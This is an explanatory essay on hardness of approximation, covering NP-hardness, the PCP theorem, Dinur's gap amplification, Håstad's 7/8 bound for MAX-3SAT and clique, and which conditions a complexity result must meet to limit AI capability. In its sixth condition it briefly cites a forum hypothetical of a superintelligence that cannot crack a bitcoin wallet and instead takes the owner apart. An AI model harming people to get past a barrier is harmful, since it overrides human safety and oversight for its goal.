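# Hardness of approximation and the limits of AI capability: what a proof would need and what complexity theory can show

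## What a hardness theorem says and what a limit on AI would need

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Its best-known results concern problems that nobody has found a fast method for, and there are good reasons to think none exists. Hardness of approximation concerns whether a fast method could at least come close to the best answer. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do even that for some problems. Several writers have used such results to argue that general AI is infeasible or that its abilities must stay modest. Whether a given theorem supports such a conclusion depends on details that the usual label, "NP-hard", leaves out.

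### Problems and running time

Suppose a delivery company has one van and wants the shortest round trip that visits every address once. Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem. With five places, including the depot, there are 12 possible trips if a trip and its reverse count as one. With ten places there are 181,440, and with twenty about 6 × 10¹⁶. Some methods are faster than listing every trip, but the worst-case running time of every known exact method still grows steeply with the number of places.

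One list of addresses with its distances is an instance. The problem is the infinite collection of all such instances, and theorists assign a complexity to the problem rather than to any single instance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains.

The company's question is an optimisation problem, because the company wants the best of many possible answers. Most of the theory deals with decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers, such as whether the map allows a round trip no longer than b kilometres. The difference matters little. If the shortest trip is a whole number of kilometres between 1 and 1,024, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find its length, because each one halves the range. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012), in *Complexity Theory*, use this binary search to justify working with decision problems almost exclusively.

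Theorists measure an algorithm by its worst-case running time t(n), the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if t(n) grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight, whereas an exponential function such as 2ⁿ doubles each time n grows by one. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, including the yes-or-no versions of sorting, linear programming and finding the shortest path between two points. Theorists treat P as a rough stand-in for what is feasible. An algorithm that takes n⁹⁹ steps runs in polynomial time but is useless in practice, though Allender and colleagues note that natural problems in P mostly have algorithms with a running time of n⁴ or less.

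### NP and reductions

The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes answers anyone can check in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. For the delivery question, the evidence is a trip within budget, which anyone can check by adding up the distances and comparing the total with the budget. A no answer has no such obvious evidence, since it is a claim about every possible trip.

Someone can find the best solution to a problem long before anyone proves that it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden on 18 March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, the researchers on the project had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528. They raised this lower bound to the length of Helsgaun's tour, proving it optimal, only on 20 May 2004, fourteen months after he found it. The whole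 computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on one machine.

Another NP problem, 3-SAT, will come up often. Its input is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition offers three alternatives, for example "the van leaves on Monday, or stop 4 waits, or the second driver works". The question is whether some setting of the variables meets every condition.

A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. For example, we might want to know whether a round trip on a road map can pass through every town exactly once, using only the roads shown. To turn this into a delivery question, we set the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if not, and make the budget equal to the number of towns. A trip then meets the budget exactly when every leg follows a road. A fast program for the delivery question would therefore also answer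 the road question quickly, so if the road question is hard, the delivery question is hard too.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that SAT, the version with conditions of any length, is NP-complete. After that, later authors could prove a new problem NP-hard with a single reduction from a problem already known to be NP-hard. 3-SAT, the road question and the delivery question are all NP-complete. If any of them had a polynomial-time algorithm, every problem in NP would have one, and P would equal NP.

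The direction of the translation matters, and it is easy to get wrong in an informal argument. Engineers often translate planning problems into SAT to solve them, which shows that such planning problems are no harder than SAT. Showing that they are as hard as SAT would require translating SAT into planning.

Two larger classes complete the list. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME, or EXP, contains the problems an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.

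### Near-best answers and typical inputs

In June 2003 the Swedish team could already certify that Helsgaun's tour was at most 0.008% longer than the best one. That bound applies to a single instance, whereas an approximation ratio is a guarantee over all instances. An algorithm for planning deliveries has ratio 1.5 if its route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, so if the shortest route is 200 km, the van drives at most 300 km. For problems where more is better, such as meeting as many 3-SAT conditions as possible, the ratio is below 1, and a ratio of 0.9 means the algorithm always meets at least nine tenths as many conditions as the best setting does. An inapproximability result is a theorem that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a stated ratio.

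Ordinary NP-hardness does not imply such a result, as the road map shows. With 1,000 towns, a trip that follows roads all the way has length 1,000, and a trip with one missing road has length 1,001. An algorithm guaranteed only to come within 1% of the shortest length need not distinguish the two cases, so the reduction gives no evidence against such an algorithm. To rule out good approximations, a reduction has to create a wide gap between the best values in the yes cases and those in the no cases. Theorists learned to build such gaps systematically with the PCP theorem of the early 1990s, a result about proofs that a reader can check by reading a few random places.

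Worst-case time is a maximum, so it also doesn't show how long an algorithm takes on typical inputs. An algorithm that is very slow on one input in a billion has the same worst-case time as one that is equally slow on all of them. Average-case hardness is a claim about inputs drawn from a stated probability distribution, and it needs its own proof. Sorting is a mild example. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Quicksort has a worse worst case than merge sort but is usually faster.

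### What the proof takes for granted

Most hardness results are conditional. They have the form "if P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time algorithm solves this problem", and nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. Eurasia Review reported in December 2026 that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the question as unsolved. In late November, after a run of AI-generated proofs, the complexity theorist Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

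Some hardness results hold without assuming that P ≠ NP. P and EXPTIME provably differ, and chess on an n × n board is one of the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides who wins from a given position.

A proof of P ≠ NP would still leave a wide range of running times open. It would permit an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes 2 to the power √n steps, where n is the number of variables. For 100 variables, that is 1,024 steps, against roughly 10³⁰ for 2ⁿ. Researchers who wanted to exclude such algorithms usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999. Under ETH, there is some constant c greater than 1 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. This is weaker than the idea that one has to try nearly every combination, which is how The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s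 biggest assumptions* described ETH. Algorithms for 3-SAT that take about 1.31ⁿ steps have existed for years and are compatible with the hypothesis.

ETH is now in serious doubt. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, counts the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in subexponential time. Anthropic announced a nearly identical result within hours. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has confirmed a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, and Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that this bound is still enough to refute ETH. However, Lean checks only the encoded statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a more serious risk than bugs in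 Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate ETH, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams, and as of early December they had not certified the proofs. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have posted another argument against ETH, and John D. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported at the end of November that a simpler refutation now exists.

If these proofs hold, ETH is false, so every theorem that assumes ETH remains true as an implication but no longer establishes its conclusion. 3-SAT remains NP-complete, because that result doesn't depend on ETH.

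### What "NP-hard" leaves open

If P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness of the van's problem means that every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find the shortest trip on infinitely many instances. (If an algorithm failed on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers for those in a table.) This implies nothing about any one instance. For a single map, there is always a fast program that just prints the answer, and the difficulty is in finding that program.

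A hardness theorem also implies nothing about inputs of a fixed size, because the theory compares growth rates and ignores constant factors and behavior below some threshold size. An algorithm that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps counts as exponential, yet at n = 10,000 it takes fewer than 3 steps, while n³ is a trillion. By n = 1,000,000, 1.0001ⁿ is the larger of the two, at more than 10⁴³. A theorem that excludes polynomial time therefore doesn't establish whether the company's van routes are above or below the size at which the exponential becomes larger. And as the road map and the sorting example showed, a near-best trip may be easy to find where the best one is hard to find, and the sets of addresses that customers really have may all be easy cases.

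*10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists similar escape routes (regularities in the particular instance, heuristics, approximation, and ways to avoid the problem altogether). Theorists have closed some of these routes for some problems, by proving that approximation is hard too, or that random instances are hard under a further assumption. The post is therefore too quick to conclude that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. Its list is more useful as a specification of what a proof of a limit on AI would have to rule out.

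### The argument and six conditions

The argument being tested is that intelligent tasks are hard problems and hard problems cannot be solved at scale, so AI will stay limited.

The technologist Ramez Naam has put forward a version of this argument, and Gwern's essay breaks it into eight numbered steps and attacks them. Much of the argument's appeal comes from using "hard" in two senses. In the opening sentence, "hard" has to mean something like NP-hard, or no theorem applies, but in the next it has to mean something much stronger, "beyond reach on the inputs and at the sizes that matter, even for a rough answer". A hardness result limits what an AI system can do only if it meets six conditions, which together connect the first meaning to the second. The order below runs roughly from conditions that the theorem's statement settles to conditions that require evidence about the world.

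1. Approximation: does the theorem rule out good-enough answers too? The NP-hardness of the shortest tour fails here. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the best possible, and few dispatchers would pay for the remainder.

2. Task: does the formal problem match the real one? In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each claimed a proof that no arithmetic circuit of polynomial size can compute certain polynomials. One such polynomial, as Eurasia Review explains, contains a term for every possible tour of a map. The company needs one affordable tour and has no use for the sum over all of them.

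3. Assumption: what does the proof rest on? Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. A limit on AI drawn from one of those papers would now hang on the outcome of the review.

4. Instances: are the inputs that occur in practice hard? SAT is NP-complete, and yet a planner that Gwern's essay describes dealt with a satellite-scheduling benchmark of 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation into SAT.

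5. Size: does the bound take effect at the sizes people deal with? Chess on an n × n board is provably intractable as n grows, but the real board has 64 squares, and programs beat every human on it. Asymptotic results can mislead in the other direction as well: the algorithms that would refute ETH have so far had little practical effect, Geekweek reports, because of their enormous hardware demands.

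6. Consequence: does failure on the problem limit what the system achieves? Suppose that factoring large numbers, on which much encryption depends, really is infeasible. Gwern points to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how the US National Security Agency got at encrypted data anyway, by stealing keys, planting hardware and exploiting faulty software. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI* there is a more extreme case, a superintelligence that cannot crack the keys to a bitcoin wallet and simply takes the owner and the computer apart.

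## How a proof rules out approximate answers

Stephen Cook proved SAT NP-complete by translating computations into formulas. In his reduction, the variables record the contents of a machine's memory at each step. The conditions, called clauses, require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to be "yes". An assignment (a choice of true or false for every variable) satisfies the formula exactly when it describes a run that ends in "yes". If the machine ends in "no" on every run, an assignment that correctly describes one of those runs satisfies every clause except the one that requires "yes".

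The gap is as narrow as in the road-map example. If the formula has 8,000 clauses, the best assignment satisfies all of them when the answer is yes and may satisfy 7,999 when it is no. An algorithm with ratio 0.99 may therefore fail to distinguish the two cases.

### Gap problems

Ruling out the ratio 0.99 requires a reduction that puts the best values of yes cases and no cases further apart. The lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (Harsha and Charikar, 2010) give the standard definition of a gap problem. For a maximisation problem and two numbers A < B, the [A, B]-gap problem is to distinguish instances whose best value is at least B from those whose best value is below A. An algorithm may give either answer on instances in between.

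If this gap problem is NP-hard, then it is also NP-hard to approximate the original problem within the ratio A/B. The proof is short. Let B be 8,000 satisfied clauses and A be 7,200, so that A/B is 0.9, and suppose some fast algorithm has ratio 0.9. On a yes instance it finds an assignment that satisfies at least 0.9 × 8,000 = 7,200 clauses. On a no instance it cannot reach 7,200, because no assignment does. Comparing its result with 7,200 therefore solves the gap problem, which a fast algorithm cannot do if P ≠ NP. (In a real theorem A and B are fractions of the number of clauses, since the formulas grow without limit.)

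For a few problems, we can build the gap by hand. The road-map reduction gave a missing road the length 2. If we make that length 1,000,001 instead, the shortest trip through 1,000 towns has length 1,000 when a full circuit of roads exists and at least 1,001,000 when none does. Such distances are unrealistic, because a detour through a third town can be far shorter than the direct leg. If we require that no direct leg be longer than a detour, this method fails, and an algorithm from 1976 guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times the shortest. In MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many 3-SAT clauses as possible, every clause counts the same, so one failed clause can't create a large gap. The reduction has to make many clauses fail at once.

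### The PCP theorem

The tool for ruling out approximate answers came from the study of proofs. An assignment of values to a formula's variables can serve as a proof that the formula is satisfiable, but checking it may mean reading all of it, since the only clause it violates could be the last one checked. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem shows that proofs can be written in another format, in which any attempted proof of a false statement has errors throughout.

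The proof-checking form of the theorem concerns a verifier, a polynomial-time algorithm that uses random bits to choose which places in a written proof to read. Every problem in NP has a verifier that uses on the order of log n random bits for an input of size n and reads a constant number of bits of the proof, however long the proof is. If the answer is yes, some proof makes the verifier accept every time. If the answer is no, the verifier rejects every purported proof with probability at least 1/2. Ten independent checks cut the chance of accepting a false proof to less than one in a thousand.

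The other form is about constraints, each of which names a few variables and lists the combinations of values it allows. The input to the gap problem is a system of q-variable constraints in which either some assignment satisfies every constraint or every assignment violates at least half of them, and the task is to tell which. This problem is NP-hard for some constant q and some fixed set of possible values.

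*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) shows that the two forms are equivalent. The construction that turns the verifier into the gap has one variable for each bit of the proof and one constraint for each possible outcome of the coin tosses. Each constraint allows exactly the values of the bits read that would make the verifier accept. An assignment is then a written proof, and the fraction of constraints it violates equals the probability of rejection, which is 0 in one case and at least 1/2 in the other. The construction is feasible because the verifier tosses few coins. Twenty tosses have 1,048,576 outcomes, and a constant multiple of log n tosses has polynomially many.

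The other direction starts with a reduction that produces the gap. The verifier runs the reduction, treats the written proof as an assignment to the resulting variables, picks one constraint at random and reads only the variables in it. If every assignment violates half the constraints, the verifier rejects half the time.

Rewriting such constraints as 3-SAT clauses preserves a gap but narrows it. A constraint on ten bits may need 1,024 clauses of ten alternatives each, and splitting each of those into eight clauses of three, using extra variables, gives 8,192. When the constraint fails, only one of its clauses may fail. So if half the constraints fail, at least one clause in 16,384 fails, and the reduction rules out only ratios above about 0.99994. The PCP theorem still establishes that, if P ≠ NP, MAX-3SAT has some constant ratio below 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat, but finding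 the true constant took further work.

Uriel Feige and colleagues discovered the link between proof checking and approximation in 1990, before the theorem was proved. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra proved part of it, and Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed the proof, which relies on the algebra of polynomials.

### Dinur's proof by small steps

Dinur's more elementary proof starts from the tiny gap that every NP-hard constraint problem already has. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. Each point is a variable, and each link is a constraint on two variables. The unsat value is the smallest fraction of constraints that any assignment violates. It is 0 if a valid colouring exists. If none exists and the network has 1,000 links, every assignment violates at least one constraint, so the unsat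 value is at least 1/1,000.

One round of Dinur's procedure turns such a network into one that has at least twice the unsat value, up to some fixed constant, and is larger by at most a constant factor C. An unsat value of 0 stays at 0. Starting from 1/1,000, about ten rounds are enough, and in general the number of rounds grows with log n. The final network is therefore larger than the original by a factor of C to the power log n, which is polynomial in n.

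Each round has three operations.

1. Preprocessing makes the network well connected. It replaces each point by a group of copies, one for each link at that point, and adds constraints requiring the copies to agree. It then adds further links whose constraints always hold. The result is an expander, a network with few links per point in which a random walk soon loses all trace of where it began. The extra constraints lower the unsat value by a constant factor.

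2. Powering enlarges the gap. It keeps the points and replaces the links by walks of t steps, for a fixed number t. A point's new value is a list that assigns an old value to every point within t/2 steps. The constraint on a walk requires the lists at its two ends to agree where they overlap and to satisfy the old constraints there.

3. Composition shrinks the set of possible values, which powering has inflated. With three colours, four links per point and walks of four steps, a list can cover 16 points, so there are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible lists. Composition replaces each constraint by a small system of constraints over eight values, again at the cost of a constant factor.

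Powering works because a walk over t links is about t times as likely to include a violated link as a single link is to be violated, as long as that chance is small. The lists may disagree with one another, so Dinur extracts one ordinary assignment from them by giving each point the value that appears most often for it in the lists around it. This assignment must violate at least the original fraction of links, and she proves that a random walk detects a violation often enough to multiply the unsat value by roughly √t. The proof needs an expander because in a badly connected network the violated links could be concentrated in one part, where a few walks would meet many of them and most walks would meet none.

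Walks on an expander behave almost like independent choices of links, but there are far fewer walks than combinations of t links. With 1,000 links and t = 10, testing every combination would mean 10³⁰ tests, and the next round would start from that number. *Derandomised tensor product gap amplification for quantum Hamiltonians* (2025) describes the use of walks as the step that lets Dinur amplify the gap without using many more random bits. *The Quantum PCP Conjecture* (2013) emphasizes that Dinur alternates between two steps, amplifying the gap by a constant factor and then repairing the structure of the constraints before amplifying again.

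Composition needs a gap-creating reduction of its own, but the argument isn't circular because it applies that reduction only to single constraints. Their size doesn't depend on n, so even a very inefficient reduction adds only a constant factor. *Revisiting Alphabet Reduction in Dinur's PCP*, by Guruswami, Opršal and Sandeep, simplifies this step using label cover and the long code, which also lead to sharp constants.

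The constants can be enormous. If preprocessing, composition and the analysis of powering together reduce the gain in the unsat value by a factor of 100, then √t has to be 200 for the value to double, and t is 40,000. With four links per point, powering alone would in every round multiply the number of links by 4³⁹⁹⁹⁹, which has more than 24,000 digits. The theorem still holds because this factor is constant, but nobody could carry out the translation. Such growth isn't necessary in these proofs, however. In the same paper, Dinur applies her procedure to an earlier construction that already has a fairly wide gap, and gets checkable proofs whose length is only n times a power of log n.

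### Label cover and parallel repetition

During the 1990s, researchers lowered the excluded ratio for MAX-3SAT several times. *Some optimal inapproximability results* (Håstad, 2002) gives the first explicit bound as 93/94, or about 0.989, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Later results lowered it to 65/66 and then to 77/80, or about 0.963. Håstad then lowered it to 7/8, the lowest value possible.

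His proof begins with a game. A referee picks a random clause from a formula and a random variable in that clause. One player sees the clause and gives values for its three variables, and the other sees only the variable and gives its value. The players can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate once play begins. They win if the first player's values make the clause true and both players give the same value for the shared variable. If the formula is satisfiable, they can always win by answering from the same satisfying assignment.

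Suppose instead that no assignment satisfies more than 90% of the clauses. The second player's answers form one assignment for the whole formula, and this assignment fails to satisfy the chosen clause in at least 10% of games. In those games, the first player either gives answers that also fail the clause, and loses, or disagrees with the second player about at least one of its variables. The referee catches a disagreement at least one time in three. The players therefore win at most (2 + 0.9)/3 of the time, or about 96.7%.

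Theorists call the underlying problem label cover. It has two groups of points, here the clauses and the variables, with links between them. Each point needs a label, which here assigns a value to each variable involved, and each link allows only certain pairs of labels. The aim is to choose labels that satisfy as many links as possible. The largest fraction of links that can be satisfied equals the players' best chance of winning.

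A gap between 100% and 96.7% is too narrow for sharp results. Longer walks in Dinur's procedure do not widen it enough, because the constructions that *Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime* (2023) discusses cannot force the satisfiable fraction below 1/2 this way. If the referee played 100 independent games one after another, the chance of winning them all would fall to about 3%. But label cover allows only one question to each player, so the referee sends 100 clauses to one player and 100 variables to the other, all at once. This is called parallel repetition. The players can now let their answer in one game depend on the questions in the others, so their chance of winning every game can exceed the product of the individual chances. Ran Raz proved that it still falls exponentially with the number of games.

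Combined with the PCP theorem, his result gives the usual starting point for sharp bounds. For every ε > 0, there is a number of labels k for which it is NP-hard to tell label-cover instances with value 1 from those with value at most ε. This number must grow as ε shrinks, because a fast algorithm always finds a labeling with value at least 1/k.

Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) proved in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* that label cover remains this hard even when every link pairs each label on one side with exactly four on the other. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns the stricter case in which labels match one to one.

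### The long code and a test of three bits

The players' answers are long, but a 3-SAT clause involves only three bits. Håstad's construction therefore encodes every possible answer in the long code, which Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Sudan had invented. The codeword for a string of u bits lists the value of every yes-or-no function of u bits on that string. There are 256 such functions of three bits, so the codeword for a three-bit string has 256 bits. The codeword for a six-bit string has 2⁶⁴ bits, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. This length lets a verifier answer any yes-or-no question about the original string by reading a single bit.

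In Håstad's basic test, the verifier picks u random clauses and one variable from each, as the referee does. It picks a random function f of the chosen variables and a random function g of all the variables in the clauses. It forms a third function h by taking the exclusive-or of f and g and flipping each value with a small probability ε. It looks up f in the codeword for the variables and g and h in the codeword for the clauses, and accepts if the bit for h is the exclusive-or of the bits for f and g. It reads the codeword for the clauses in a way that excludes assignments that break the chosen clauses.

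A correct proof passes with probability 1 − ε, and random bits pass half the time. Håstad proved that the two players can use any proof that passes with probability (1 + δ)/2 to win the repeated game with probability at least 4εδ². With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, a proof that passes 55% of the time would let them win at least 0.04% of the time. If the game is repeated enough times that the players cannot win this often when the statement is false, then no proof of a false statement passes 55% of the time.

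The number of repetitions stays constant as n grows, so the written proof has polynomial length, but the constant factor in that length is too large for the proof to be physically written out. Even if the winning chance fell as fast as in independent games, reducing it from 96.7% to below 0.04% would take 231 repetitions. The codeword for the 693 variables in the 231 clauses would have 2 to the power 2⁶⁹³ bits, a number with more than 10²⁰⁸ digits.

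Each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses corresponds to an equation stating that the exclusive-or of three variables is 0 or 1. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish systems in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can. "Nearly all" cannot be strengthened to "all" unless P equals NP, because Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can determine in polynomial time whether all the equations can hold at once.

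### Håstad's theorem for MAX-3SAT

Each of these equations translates into four clauses. Four of the eight settings of its three variables make the equation false, and each clause excludes one of those four. A setting that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and any other setting satisfies exactly three. For example, 2,000 equations become 8,000 clauses. An assignment that satisfies 1,980 of the equations satisfies 7,980 clauses, while one that satisfies only half the equations satisfies 4,000 + 3,000 = 7,000 clauses.

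This already gives a gap very close to 7/8 between formulas that are nearly satisfiable and those that are far from satisfiable. Håstad used a test designed for clauses to strengthen the yes case to completely satisfiable formulas. Bhangale and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Inapproximability of Generalized Linear Equations over a Finite Group*, state the resulting theorem that, for every ε > 0, approximating MAX-3SAT within 7/8 + ε is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies every clause.

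The bound matches what random guessing achieves. A clause on three distinct variables is false for only one of their eight settings, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Of 8,000 such clauses, it satisfies 7,000 on average. An algorithm can guarantee at least 7,000 by fixing the variables one at a time, each time choosing the value that gives the higher expected number of satisfied clauses when the remaining variables are set at random.

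For a formula with 8,000 clauses, improving from 87.5% to 88.5% would mean satisfying 7,080 clauses instead of 7,000. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 88.5% on all satisfiable formulas of this kind, even though each has an assignment that satisfies every clause. The number 8,000 only illustrates the ratio, since hardness theorems imply nothing about formulas of a fixed size.

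Whether a perfect solution exists can greatly change the achievable ratio. Exclusive-or equations are an extreme example, and Bhangale and Zhang analyse a milder one. Each variable is a pair of numbers modulo 4, and each constraint requires three variables, after fixed shifts, to add up to (0, 1) or (1, 0). Random guessing satisfies one constraint in eight on average. When almost all the constraints can be satisfied together, but not all, doing better than one in eight is NP-hard. If all of them can, a fast algorithm satisfies half, and doing better than half is NP-hard. A bound for almost satisfiable instances can therefore badly overstate the difficulty of fully satisfiable ones.

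### From constraints to cliques

A gap in one problem can carry over to another that looks different. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, such as a group of people who all know each other. The clique problem is to find the largest one. Feige and colleagues turned constraints into cliques as follows.

Each clause gets one point for every setting of its three variables that makes it true. Each clause has seven such settings, so 8,000 clauses give 56,000 points. A link joins two points if their settings give the same value to every variable they share. Two points from the same clause are never linked, since their settings disagree about at least one variable. A clique therefore contains at most one point per clause, and its settings combine into one assignment that satisfies every clause represented. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies k clauses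 picks out k points that are all linked to each other. The largest clique therefore has exactly as many points as the largest number of clauses an assignment can satisfy.

A satisfiable formula gives a graph with a clique of 8,000 vertices, while a formula from Håstad's no case gives a graph with no clique much larger than 7,000. An algorithm that approximated the largest clique within a ratio noticeably better than 7/8 could tell these cases apart, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

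Repetition then widens the gap. Each point in a new network is a pair of old points, and two pairs are linked if their entries in each position are equal or linked. If the largest clique in the old network has size k, the largest in the new one has size k², because the entries in each position must form a clique. The largest clique now has size 8,000² in one case and about 7,000² in the other, a ratio of 0.77. Using longer sequences instead of pairs gives the figures below, where one round is the original network.

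| Rounds | Ratio of no case to yes case | Points in the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 56,000 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 3.1 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 0.51 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.0 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 20 | 0.07 | 9.2 × 10⁹⁴ |

For any fixed number of rounds, the size of the network is polynomial in the number of clauses. The ratio can therefore go below any constant, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant ratio for clique. More efficient constructions give a much stronger bound. When the original formula has 8,000 clauses, each round multiplies the number of points by 56,000, so a hardness proof that relies on twenty rounds concerns networks far larger than any computer could store.

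The same repetition does not work for MAX-3SAT. Requiring twenty random clauses to all be satisfied is a condition on up to 60 variables, so it is no longer a 3-SAT clause. Converting it back into three-literal clauses would lose what repetition had gained. This loss is unavoidable because a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average.

### Finding the gap in a claimed proof

Anyone who claims that a task is hard even to approximate should be able to give two scores. The best solution reaches the first score when the source problem's answer is yes, and no solution reaches the second when the answer is no. For a maximisation task, the proof rules out approximation ratios above the second score divided by the first.

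Suppose a paper reduces 3-SAT to a planning task, so that a plan achieving every goal exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This proves that perfect plans are hard to find. Whether it also proves that good plans are hard to find depends on how many goals a plan can still achieve when the formula is unsatisfiable. If that could be all but one, the proof does not rule out a fast planner that always comes within one goal of the best.

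A reduction can lose the gap even if it starts from Håstad's theorem. Suppose the reduction turns each of the 8,000 clauses into a goal and adds 792,000 routine goals that any plan achieves. The best plan then achieves 800,000 goals in the yes case and about 799,000 in the no case. The ratio rises from 0.875 to nearly 0.999, so the paper's proof doesn't rule out a planner that always achieves 99% of the possible goals.

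## Optimisation problems with no good approximation

NP-hard problems differ greatly in how wide a gap a reduction can create. Fast algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best answer for some problems, but if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful approximation for others.

Grading these problems requires one scale for both maximisation and minimisation. *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Trevisan, 2004) uses a factor of at least 1 for both. An algorithm has factor 2 if the value of its answer is always at most twice the minimum or, for maximisation, at least half the maximum. On this scale, Håstad's ratio of 7/8 for MAX-3SAT becomes a factor of 8/7. In the table, n is the number of towns, points in a network or elements to cover, depending on the problem, and ε is any positive number, however small.

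| Grade | Problem | Best factor in polynomial time | Factor ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily close | Knapsack | 1 + ε | 1 (exact solution) | P ≠ NP |
| Arbitrarily close | Travelling salesman in the plane | 1 + ε | 1 (exact solution) | P ≠ NP |
| Constant | MAX-3SAT, three distinct variables per clause | 8/7 | 8/7 − ε | P ≠ NP |
| Logarithmic | Set cover | about ln n | (1 − ε) ln n | P ≠ NP |
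| Polynomial | Clique | about n(log log n)²/(log n)³ | n^(1−ε) | P ≠ NP |
| Polynomial | Graph colouring | n divided by a power of log n | n^(1−ε) | P ≠ NP |
| None | Travelling salesman, arbitrary distances | none | even 2ⁿ | P ≠ NP |

None of these limits depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the table stands whether that hypothesis is true or false.

The results at the extremes of the table date from the 1970s, when Sahni and Gonzales showed in *P-Complete Problems and Approximate Solutions* that linear-time algorithms find near-optimal solutions to some NP-complete problems, while for others approximation is itself NP-complete. (They wrote "P-complete" for what is now called NP-complete.) Most of the limits in between were proved only with the PCP theorem.

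The grades describe a pattern among the problems people study. Trevisan notes that, if P ≠ NP, artificial problems exist with practically any threshold, and he also lists natural exceptions. One is placing k facilities so that the farthest customer is as near as possible, when distances depend on the direction of travel. The best approximation factor for this problem grows like log* k, the number of times one must take the logarithm of k to reach 1 or less. For every k up to 2 to the power 65,536, log* k is at most 5.

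### Arbitrarily close

In the knapsack problem, a company wants the most valuable load that a van can carry within a weight limit. An exact method fills in a table that records, for every possible total value, the lightest load with that value. Filling in the table takes too long only when the values are large numbers, and rounding makes them small.

Suppose there are 100 parcels, each light enough to travel alone, and the most valuable is worth €1,000,000. Rounding every value down to a multiple of €100 loses less than €100 per parcel and less than €10,000 in all, which is 1% of the most valuable parcel's value. The best load is worth at least as much as that parcel, so the company loses less than 1% of the best value. The table needs at most a million entries, and filling it takes about 100 million steps. Reducing the error limit to 0.1% makes the table ten times as long.

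An approximation scheme is a method like this one, which reaches any factor above 1 in polynomial time. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell found such schemes for the travelling salesman problem when the towns are points in the plane and distances are straight lines. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz proved in *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problems* (1976) that finding the shortest tour is still NP-hard in that case. A scheme may still be impractical, because its running time has to be polynomial only in n and can rise very steeply as ε shrinks.

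### Set cover

Suppose the company wants to open as few depots as possible while still reaching every address. Each possible depot corresponds to the set of addresses it can serve, and the set cover problem is to choose the fewest sets that together contain every address.

The obvious method is greedy and repeatedly opens the depot that reaches the most uncovered addresses. For n addresses, it opens at most about ln n times as many depots as necessary, and ln 10,000 is 9.2. If 20 depots can cover all 10,000 addresses, then at every stage those 20 cover whatever is left, so one of them covers at least a twentieth of it. Each greedy step therefore leaves at most 19/20 of the uncovered addresses. After 185 steps fewer than one address is left, which means none.

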